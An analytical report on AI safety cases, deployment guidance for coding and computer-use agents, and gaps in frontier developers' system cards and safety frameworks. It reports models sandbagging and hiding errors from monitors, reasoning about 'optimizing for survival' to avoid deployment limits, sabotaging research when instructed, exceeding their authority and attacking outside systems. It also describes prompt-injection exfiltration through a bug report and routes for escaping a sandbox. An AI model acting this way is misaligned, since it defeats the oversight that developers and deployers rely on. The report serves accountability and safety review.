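*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training.

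The developer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that it can support with evidence. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the main claim might be that the release does not unacceptably increase the risk of a severe cyberattack. One supporting claim would be that few attackers can get past the refusals and the monitor, and another would be that OpenAI stops those who do before they can complete a campaign. The card contains test results for the first supporting claim. For the second, OpenAI describes how it reviews accounts and restricts or bans users, but gives no figure for how quickly it does so. Writing out the argument this way would make the missing evidence obvious.

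A safety case can still be wrong. The developer chooses the claims and the evidence, and it usually wants to release the model. Someone with access to the confidential evidence and no stake in the release would need to look for the weakest step in the argument.

Arguing that a model will be safe to train is harder, because the developer doesn't yet know what it will be able to do. Smaller experiments can provide some evidence. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it studied model behaviour and checked its safeguards in smaller runs.

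The simplest safety case is that a model is unable to cause severe harm, but this argument is becoming less useful. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports Apollo's warning that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on inability. For models like this, a developer would have to rely more on evidence that the model won't attempt sabotage or that safeguards would stop it.

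## Guidance for companies that deploy models and agents

A system card describes how a model behaved in its developer's tests, but a company that deploys the model connects it to tools, files, accounts and networks that the developer has never seen. A chatbot's bad answer usually does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, can delete a database or send out confidential files by itself.

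A model that is almost harmless when it can read only one folder can be dangerous when it has the passwords to a company's servers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, warns that documents that cover only the model may give regulators and buyers false assurance.

### Who is responsible for what

The developer controls the model's training and refusals, and any classifiers and monitoring on the developer's own servers. The deployer chooses the tools, data, permissions and network access, and decides when a person must approve an action. OpenAI's instructions for computer use, in which a model operates a browser or desktop, make the customer's application responsible for the session, permissions and cleanup.

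For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the division of responsibility depends on where the agent runs. When Anthropic hosts cloud sessions, it puts each one in a separate virtual machine, limits network access and logs all operations. A customer that runs these sessions on its own infrastructure is responsible for isolation, outbound traffic and the credentials for its code repositories.

Some products involve more than two parties. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, runs on OpenAI's models and lets businesses build agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither HubSpot nor its customers can fully see what the other contributes. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model.

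Responsibility for monitoring is also shared. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use in the public release, but it cannot always stop an agent automatically when something goes wrong. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's technical guide for customers, states that the company can automatically stop a conversation only if the customer's software preserves the conversation's context in one of three ways. Otherwise OpenAI can only issue alerts, and the customer has to set up a system to receive them.

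The monitor also works with a delay, so an agent may finish a harmful action before OpenAI notices, and stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. OpenAI asks customers to halt any remaining actions, keep the records and have a person check what changed. Because the monitor can miss problems, OpenAI tells customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

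### What the developers recommend

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in a sandbox that usually lets it write only to the user's working folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of May 2026. In Manual mode, Claude Code restricts writes outside the working folder only by asking the user for permission. Anthropic warns that an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can. Users who want a technical barrier in Claude Code have to turn on sandboxing.

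In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic compares several options for stronger isolation. Lightweight sandboxes and standard containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let the agent's code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel. For agents that operate a computer, Anthropic suggests a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, and OpenAI tells users not to put personal files or credentials inside.

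Codex has no network access by default. A separate filter restricts which sites the agent can reach, but it is also off by default, so a user who turns on the network without enabling the filter gives Codex unrestricted outbound access. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026).

A network filter can also let data leak. Anthropic says its sandbox by default checks the name of the site a program asks for but doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise where it is sending data. The agent can also send data to any site on the allowed list, so Anthropic recommends listing only the sites the agent needs.

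Both companies recommend keeping passwords and access keys out of the agent's reach. A separate program called a proxy can add the key to approved requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing the key. In Codex's cloud version, OpenAI removes the customer's stored secrets before the agent starts work. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* acknowledges that the agent's code may still be able to read the key that connects its environment to OpenAI. OpenAI therefore limits that key to making the connection.

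Anthropic's advice about passwords is less consistent. Anthropic suggests keeping login details away from a model that operates a computer, but its *Computer use tool* also explains how to put a username and password in the prompt when a task requires a login. Anthropic warns that doing so increases the danger from prompt injection.

OpenAI leaves Codex's activity logging off by default and recommends that companies leave the text of users' prompts out of the logs unless their policy allows storing it. OpenAI logs its own employees' prompts so that its security team can work out what a user asked for when Codex does something unusual. If a company cuts off Codex's network access, Codex cannot send records to the company's log server, so the company has to allow that one connection or run Codex in the cloud.

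Both developers discuss prompt injection at length. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will sometimes follow commands in a webpage or image even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Its classifiers scan screenshots for such commands and, when they find one, steer the model to check whether it came from the user. Customers can ask Anthropic to turn this protection off. It also asks companies to explain the risks to end users and get their consent before enabling computer use in a product. OpenAI reduces Codex's exposure to prompt injection by having it search a stored index of the web by default instead of live pages.

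Google gave similar advice when it released its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model in October 2025. It recommended a sandboxed environment, lists of allowed and blocked sites, and logging. If the model marked an action as needing confirmation, the deployer had to ask the user.

### When a model approves another model's actions

By default, Codex sends approval requests to the user. OpenAI also offers a reviewer agent that can decide instead, and uses it for its own staff. The reviewer denies actions it rates as critical risk and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorization. If the review fails or times out, the action does not go ahead.

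By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Users can still require approval for particular actions, and an organisation can turn auto mode off.

This can be safer than it sounds, because people who see constant requests tend to approve them without reading them. Good isolation also reduces the number of requests. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut them by 84% in its own use. A deployer would also want to know how many dangerous actions the automatic reviewer misses, but neither company gives that figure in its security guide.

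OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, offers sample instructions that make Astra work more independently, because it asks for clarification more often than earlier models did. One tells the model that it does not need permission for reversible tasks and should not add warnings, "approval flows" or safety checklists in response to "hypothetical risk".

The sample instructions exclude clearly destructive or irreversible actions and require the user's approval of the finished result before the model publishes or deploys it. OpenAI presents the instructions as a way to get work done faster, but they also affect safety. In the AI Security Institute's simulation, explicit limits sharply reduced Astra's unrequested attacks. None of OpenAI's sample prompts specifies which systems an agent must leave alone, though a deployer could easily add this.

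### Whether the guidance names the danger

Anthropic's secure deployment guide includes a threat model in which an agent may take unintended actions because of prompt injection or model error. It refers readers to the system card of the model they use for evaluation details. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that code written by an agent can reach any files, credentials and networks available to it, but mentions no dangerous capabilities.

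OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model yet" in *Using GPT-6*, and links to an account of its strengthened safeguards. It does not mention in the guide itself that Astra reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. (OpenAI's May guide to Codex is older than Astra, so its silence on the subject means nothing.)

A deployer needs to know a model's dangerous capabilities to choose the right isolation. Most of the guidance concerns an agent that makes a mistake or is tricked, but a highly skilled agent could also attack the isolation itself. Anthropic writes that a kernel flaw "could theoretically enable escape" from its lightweight sandbox. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took full control of an operating system.

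An ordinary deployment is much less likely to end this way, because OpenAI gave Astra favourable conditions in those tests and restricts what the public version can do. Still, the result gives companies a reason to choose a virtual machine over a lightweight sandbox. OpenAI could include this recommendation and the reason for it in the guide its customers use to set up the model.

### A coding agent with a repository and the internet

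Suppose a software company gives Codex, running Astra, internet access and lets it fix bugs that the public reports in the company's code repository. OpenAI documents at least four relevant risks in the Astra card. Astra has Critical cyber capability, it occasionally exceeds its authority in ordinary coding work, a small share of prompt injections still succeed, and its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

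OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which dates from May 2026 or earlier, describes how Codex could leak data when it has internet access. An attacker files a bug report with a command that supposedly reproduces the bug. When Codex reads the report and runs the command, the command sends the description of the latest code change to the attacker's server.

Several settings would stop this attack. The company could leave internet access off, which is the default once setup is finished, or allow only a short list of sites that excludes the attacker's server. It could also restrict Codex to web requests that retrieve information, which would block the command because it sends data. This last setting is weaker because an attacker could rewrite the command to hide the data in the address of a page it retrieves, so the company should still restrict the sites.

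For companies that limit which sites an agent can reach, OpenAI offers a ready-made list of places where programmers commonly get software. The list includes GitHub and PyPI, where almost anyone can publish, so data could leak through them. An agent that could upload to these sites could also attempt a supply-chain attack like the one in the AI Security Institute's simulation. Limiting the agent to retrieval-only requests on the listed sites would let it download packages while making it much harder for it to publish anything.

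OpenAI recommends other precautions across its guides. The company should:

- keep valuable keys out of the agent's environment
- review the agent's changes and its record of what it did
- check instruction files in the repository, because Astra is more sensitive to them than earlier models
- set up its software to receive and act on monitoring alerts.

Following all of this guidance would greatly reduce the danger, but the company still could not estimate how much risk remains. OpenAI measured the rate of misbehaviour in simulated coding work using its own employees' tasks, and it doesn't explain how the rate would change with different tools, permissions or instructions.

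OpenAI also offers the same sample prompts for the whole GPT-6 family without adjusting them for each model's cyber capability. The monitoring guide covers how to stop the agent and check its changes after an alert, but it has no steps for warning an outside organisation that the agent may have attacked. Such steps seem an obvious thing to include after the real attacks of July 2026.

A developer could fix much of this by listing the recommended settings next to each risk in the card. If OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because it assumed that deployers would restrict network access, deployers should be able to read that assumption in the card.

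### What deployers publish about their own agents

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and chose 30 agents that were publicly available, could do general-purpose work and had significant reach. The sample contained 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. For each agent, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information in public sources, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. About a quarter replied, and only four offered substantive comments.

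Eight of the 45 items for each agent concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across all the agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries, or 56%.

| Type of agent | Safety items with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat products | 42 of 96 | 44% |

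The researchers found no published results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. They counted four agents with a system card covering the agent itself, though a case study in the same paper counts only two. The four are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and all come from companies that also develop the underlying model. So no company in the sample that built an agent on another developer's model had published a system card for it, even though most of the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

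Enterprise platforms mostly documented safety through data security certificates. Such a certificate can show that a company protects customer records, but it is little evidence of how an agent behaves when it opens a malicious webpage. HubSpot hired a security firm to test Breeze but published neither the method nor the results. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described guardrails that customers could set up but didn't document any sandboxing or containment. These platforms leave much of the safety work to their customers, who probably know the least about the model.

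Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, had one of the highest levels of autonomy in the sample. Once a user gave it a task, it worked without asking for approval. The researchers found no safety evaluation or outside testing of the agent, although Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to hijack Comet with malicious web content.

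The survey covers only what companies publish, so a company that tests thoroughly in private would look the same as one that doesn't test. Business customers may also receive documents under contract that the public never sees. But the researchers note that the nine agents with published capability scores often lacked published safety evaluations. Confidentiality alone doesn't explain this well, since a company that can publish how well its agent uses a computer could usually publish at least a summary of its safety tests.

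### What EU law requires developers to pass on

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to share information with companies that build those models into their own AI systems. The information must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own legal obligations.

Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents. They include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, how the model interacts with outside software and hardware, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the tools needed to integrate it. Providers must also describe the training data where applicable.

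Annex XII does not include the results of dangerous-capability evaluations among the items a provider must supply. Providers of the most powerful models must document their evaluations and adversarial testing, but that documentation is for the EU's AI Office. A provider could therefore supply every item in the annex without mentioning that its model can write working exploits. The provider might still breach the broader duty to explain the model's capabilities and limitations, depending on how regulators interpret it.

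This part of the Act also covers only companies that build a model into their own system. The software company in the earlier example uses a finished agent, so it has no right to this information under Article 53 and has to rely on the system card, the public guides and whatever its contract with OpenAI provides.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for others to download. Deployers can run the model on their own computers, where the developer's classifiers, identity checks and monitoring do not apply. Users can also retrain the model to stop it refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

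A developer has to consider what an open-weight model could do after someone removes its safeguards. OpenAI tested this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model to perform as well as possible on biological and cyber tasks and concluded that the model still did not reach OpenAI's High threshold. It also warned that some deployers would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products.

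Deployers can get some of these safeguards ready-made. HubSpot, for example, protects Breeze with Purple Llama, a set of safety tools that Meta publishes openly. Such tools can stop a company's customers from misusing its product, but they don't stop a malicious user from downloading the same model and running it without them.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from having to give documentation to companies that build on it, unless the model is powerful enough to be classed as a systemic risk. A company that uses an exempt model may therefore have the most safety work to do despite having the weakest legal right to documentation. But it can test the model with the safeguards removed, which customers of a hosted model usually cannot do.

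## Whether a named threat reaches the risk assessment and the safeguards

A developer can name a danger in its safety framework and leave it out of the system card, or report a test without explaining what the result means for the release. To check for this, a reader can treat integration as a chain of five links:

1. The developer names the threat and describes how the harm could happen.
2. It tests whether the model could cause or contribute to that harm.
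3. It gives a determination on whether the model has reached the relevant threshold.
4. It matches the threat to a safeguard.
5. It states the risk that remains with the safeguard in place.

*Safety & Security Framework* (2025), an example policy on METR's website, has a similar sequence. The developer analyses each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

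Even if a developer's documentation follows a named threat through to the risk assessment and the safeguards, the model may be unsafe, because the test may be weak or the safeguard inadequate. If the documentation omits one of these steps, a reader knows what to ask the developer. The omission doesn't prove neglect, since the developer may have done work that it never published.

To trace a threat, a reader can start with the framework and note the threat's name, its threshold and what the developer must do when a model reaches it. The reader then looks for the same threat in the card, where it may have a different name. Misalignment, for example, can come up under alignment, cybersecurity or internal use. The reader can then check whether the tests concern this threat and whether the safeguards would work against the actor behind it. Banning an account can stop a criminal but not a model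 that misbehaves on the developer's own computers.

### A chain with all five links

In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI connects the threat of cyber misuse to both its risk assessment and its safeguards. It identifies the threat as sustained campaigns by human attackers, tests the model for three skills that past severe attacks required, and treats the model as having High cyber capability because it cannot rule that level out.

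OpenAI connects the threat to the safeguards by sorting cyber requests into three categories. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate and educational work that someone could still misuse. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation and large-scale scanning. Harmful actions include stealing passwords or data from other people's systems. OpenAI uses the same categories to train the model, label what its monitor should catch and choose accounts for human review, so a reader can compare the safeguards' coverage with the threat model.

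OpenAI also tested whether the monitor applied these categories correctly. Paid testers spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous material that the monitor failed to block. They submitted 279 reports, and experts confirmed 132 of them. OpenAI concluded that the monitor still needed strengthening.

OpenAI's threat model concerns whole campaigns, but the monitor classifies individual prompts and responses, so an attacker could split a campaign into small requests that each look low-risk. OpenAI lists this danger among the remaining risks and calls it "under-studied". It also tracks each account over time, which may reveal a split campaign unless the attacker uses several accounts.

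OpenAI also explains to deployers in *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, that it treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High and sends high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. A company building on the model can therefore learn about the danger and why some of its requests may get a weaker answer.

Outsiders still see only part of the evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used an internal Safeguards Report when it judged the safeguards sufficient. The card summarises that report and leaves out details that could help attackers.

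### How the chain breaks

If a framework leaves out a threat, that threat may not reach the risk assessment. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company handles persuasion outside that framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI therefore has some safeguards against persuasion, but its Preparedness Framework sets no persuasion threshold that readers can compare a model with.

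A broad risk category can also hide gaps in testing. A developer may list CBRN weapons as one risk but test for only some of them. OpenAI, for instance, concentrates on biological and chemical threats and says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Readers may therefore be unable to tell from a CBRN determination whether a model could help with a nuclear weapon.

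Several other examples come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. It campaigns for stricter rules, so it writes as a critic. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a failure at the testing stage. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, versus 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for a new evaluation after "a material increase in performance".

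When the Midas Project asked about this, Google first answered that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. It later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. Either way, the commitment as Gallagher quotes it depends on performance, which had risen sharply. Google may well have done the tests, but it had published no results that readers could match to the updated version.

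A determination can also go out of date. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that experts were concerned the models involved had crossed into a category that required OpenAI to pause their development, which is the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cyber, according to SiliconANGLE's August article *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities*. High may have been the right rating, since one successful attack doesn't show that a model can break into many hardened systems. But after an incident like this, a developer should explain whether its earlier determination still holds.

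Developers sometimes release a model even though a test result crosses their own threshold. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts as an agent. Even if a coding model deserved an exception, xAI should have written it into the framework before seeing the score.

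A developer may define levels of risk without committing to do anything at each one. Gallagher criticizes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework for having risk tiers with no binding safeguards attached. Anthropic added cyber safeguards to Claude Fable 5 without such a requirement, and it had placed the underlying model in the lower cyber tier. Still, readers can't tell from the framework what would change if a model moved up a tier.

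### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and misalignment

GPT-5.3-Codex's card also doesn't follow one threat all the way through the risk assessment to the safeguards. The threat is that a model with strong hacking skills might sabotage OpenAI's research or copy itself out of the company's systems. Days after the release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of lacking the safeguards that its framework required against this threat. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and the company's reply.

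The disputed clause is in a table in the OpenAI Preparedness Framework. For each threshold, one column describes the associated risk and the next lists safeguards. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment. That entry does not mention any other capability.

According to the risk column, models that can bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk, but the column describes this danger "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

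The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as written, so High cyber capability alone triggers the requirement. OpenAI reads the two columns together, so a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy. In a note in the card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it would clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard responds to a risk in the neighbouring column. There is also less reason to require safeguards against a model escaping or sabotaging research if it can't work alone for long enough to do either.

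But the framework's wording favours the Midas Project. OpenAI included conditions in the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment", and long-range autonomy isn't among them. A second table also supports this reading. In its entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. OpenAI could answer that this appears under the heading "Potential response" and that the entry concerns models that have long-range autonomy, though the sentence itself doesn't limit the requirement to them.

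Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project added that if the wording really was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the company needs to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Proxy evaluations measure something related to the ability in question, such as TerminalBench, which OpenAI used to test work on a computer's command line. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or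 threshold for long-range autonomy.

The other evidence is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the long, multi-stage challenges that Irregular set it, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. But OpenAI wrote that the model's results on its cyber range suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model and saw it still finding new results after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

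OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently for the two threats. Because it could not rule out High cyber capability, it applied the misuse safeguards as a precaution. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but it went without the misalignment safeguards because that capability had not been clearly demonstrated. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card why it took a precaution against one threat and not the other. It may have thought that a misaligned model was much less likely to cause harm than a human attacker, which would be a reasonable argument if it had set out the evidence.

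Some of that evidence would have to concern the model's tendencies. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was inclined to escape or sabotage research, and that its internal monitoring suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. Apollo Research also found low rates of deception, but it found that the model sometimes underperformed deliberately and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. When Apollo told the model to sabotage AI research, its average best score over ten attempts was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Together, Apollo's observations of this behavior and the sabotage score make the threat worth testing directly, though neither shows that the model would sabotage OpenAI on its own.

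The last two links are the weakest. OpenAI says its after-the-fact monitoring of internal use was not adequate for a Safeguards Report. The section on remaining risk covers the safeguards against malicious users, but does not estimate or describe the risk that remains from a misaligned model inside the company.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. Its release decision is easier to defend than its documentation, because the model may have been too limited to carry out this threat. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release and explained the change, so that readers would have known which rule applied even if they disagreed with it.

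In July, OpenAI paused a long-running model other than GPT-5.3-Codex because of failures that its tests had missed. Those failures support the critics' concern about relying on proxies, but they don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

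### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI created a second set of thresholds in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's and the EU's requirements. The framework covers four risks: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes tiers 1 to 3 for each risk except harmful manipulation, for which it calls its approach "exploratory".

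On 14 September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a new allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog. The group said OpenAI had failed to publish required risk assessments, including for loss of control, for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. According to the article, the models' system cards neither assign nor mention tiers.

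The article describes OpenAI's duty more strictly than the framework does. It says that OpenAI committed itself to giving each new model a tier in all four categories and to taking different safeguards at each tier. OpenAI wrote something looser, in three separate passages:

- It will "estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers".
- When deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".
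- When a model launches, it will publish "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting".

The text does not commit OpenAI to publishing a tier for every risk and every model. It describes the tiers and gives examples but does not list required safeguards, whereas METR's example policy describes the safeguards for each tier.

Even under the looser wording, OpenAI should at least have reviewed the tiers before releasing these models, because the passage about accepting risk has no exception for impractical cases. OpenAI also says in the framework that it records its assessment results in a model report, which it identifies as the transparency report that California requires. It could have put the tiers in a document other than the card, but it pointed to no such document in its statements to Fortune.

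OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and shared its findings through its system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation of our approach" to the most serious risks, and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. In May, OpenAI had likewise written that the two frameworks together described its practices, but also that the newer one was its official framework under California's law.

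How far the reply answers the allegation depends on whether a reader can work out the missing tiers from a determination under the Preparedness Framework:

| Risk in the newer framework | Closest Preparedness category | Can a reader infer the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity | Mostly: Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical | Mostly for biological and chemical threats, but not for radiological and nuclear ones |
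| Harmful manipulation | None | No, and the framework describes no tiers |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement, in part | No |

Readers lose very little from the missing number for cyber offence, because Tier 3 uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold. OpenAI determined that Astra was Critical, so a reader can reasonably conclude that it belongs in Tier 3, though OpenAI could have confirmed this in one sentence.

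Harmful manipulation is a different case because OpenAI had no tier to assign. OpenAI says in its framework that it is still in the early stages of developing an assessment, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That explains the missing tier, but a system card could still identify the threat and describe the monitoring.

The allegation is strongest for loss of control, because OpenAI says in its framework that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of that harm. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory in the same framework, and could argue that a number would give a false impression of precision, but if it made such an estimate for Astra, it could have published at least a summary.

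A determination would also have been informative because it is hard to tell which tier Astra belongs in. Tier 2 describes a model that works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra's attack on a browser is evidence of expert-level work, but the evidence on evading detection is mixed. Astra hid most of its deliberate errors in OpenAI's sandbagging test, but was much less successful at evading monitors that could also see its actions.

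The tiers add to the difficulty. A Tier 1 model lacks abilities approaching those of human experts, while a Tier 2 model has expert-level ability and can also evade detection. A model that works like an expert but can't reliably evade monitors fits neither description. OpenAI would have had to explain how it classifies such a model, and doing so might have shown that the tiers needed changing.

The threat is named, OpenAI reported tests in the Astra card, and it monitors internal use as a safeguard. But no determination connects the three, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI considers Astra's results normal for its tier or a reason for stronger measures.

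### When one assessment covers several threats

In its reply, OpenAI reasonably objects to the five-link test on the grounds that a developer shouldn't have to repeat the same work under every heading. A model needs many of the same skills to help a criminal break into a company as to escape its developer's systems, so one set of hacking tests can provide evidence about both threats.

Assessments of criminal misuse and misalignment usually overlap most in capability tests. A developer can assume that a criminal wants to cause harm, but it has to test whether a model will attack without being asked. The developer also needs different safeguards, with identity checks and refusals to address the criminal, and isolation and monitoring of its own systems to address the model. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could reuse its hacking results to assess the misalignment threat, but not its evidence about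 account bans.

For readers to check a combined assessment, the card needs to state:

- which named threats the assessment covers, in the framework's own terms
- which ability or step the threats share, and which parts need separate evidence
- what the developer concluded about each threat, including how any two sets of thresholds correspond
- which safeguards address each threat, and what risk remains.

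OpenAI did part of this for Astra when it tied the Critical cyber determination to safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. That does not cover loss of control without hacking.

A short table in the card could provide the remaining information. For cyber offence, it could equate Critical with Tier 3 and cite the existing evidence. For loss of control, it could give a provisional tier, or explain why none fits and what OpenAI did instead. For harmful manipulation, it could state that OpenAI made no determination before release and relies on monitoring, and give a date by which OpenAI will publish the findings.

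## How omissions are found

Omissions are hard to find by reading one card closely, because nothing in the text shows where information is missing. Outsiders find most omissions by comparing a card with a checklist, other cards or events after the release. Rating organisations make some of these comparisons for readers who don't have the time.

Omissions in system cards take six main forms:

- The developer publishes no card.
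- The card appears after people have started using the model.
- The card leaves out a risk that readers had reason to expect.
- The developer reports a result but not the method behind it.
- The developer describes a test but not its result.
- The developer reports a bad result where few readers will notice it.

Anyone can spot a missing system card on release day, but finding a bad result that the developer has played down requires reading the whole document and comparing its summary with the details.

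### Missing and late cards

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. The description was fair, since OpenAI released the more capable o3, with a card, the same week. But GPT-4.1 was better at many tasks than GPT-4o, which had a card, so readers had some reason to expect one. Without it, they had to trust OpenAI that the improvements raised no new dangers.

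Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, calling the release experimental, but did not publish a model card until mid-April, and that card was short. The report that Reed and colleagues later assessed came out on 27 June, about three months after the public release.

By 2026, the largest developers usually published a card with each major model. OpenAI released the Astra card on 3 September, the day it began giving customers access to the model. Free Systems, which condenses model cards into trading cards, has covered 24 models released between February and September 2026. They come from nine developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The collection can't show how many models came out without a card, because Free Systems chose which models to include.

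It is also harder now to tell when a card is late, because developers release models in stages. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, and opened it to the public on 9 July. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon about two weeks before the public could use it. A card that is on time for the public may be late for the first companies to connect the model to their systems. A developer could settle this by stating in its framework which release stage requires a card.

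Recent disputes more often concern missing results or conclusions than missing cards. For example, Google's new version of Deep Think had no results of its own, and the risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra were missing.

### The STREAM checklist

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, has 28 criteria in six categories. Its first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities.

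| Category | Criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would count for or against a dangerous capability, and an example question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompting and tools |
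| Performance | 3 | Typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why no human comparison was possible |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected future results, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

Graders give a report one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and nothing otherwise. Each criterion has a minimum, which earns the half point, and further requirements for full credit. For the criterion on example questions, a developer earns half a point by printing one question with a sample answer, and the full point by also stating whether the question is typical of the test. Graders skip criteria that don't apply to a test, such as the three about human graders when software grades the answers.

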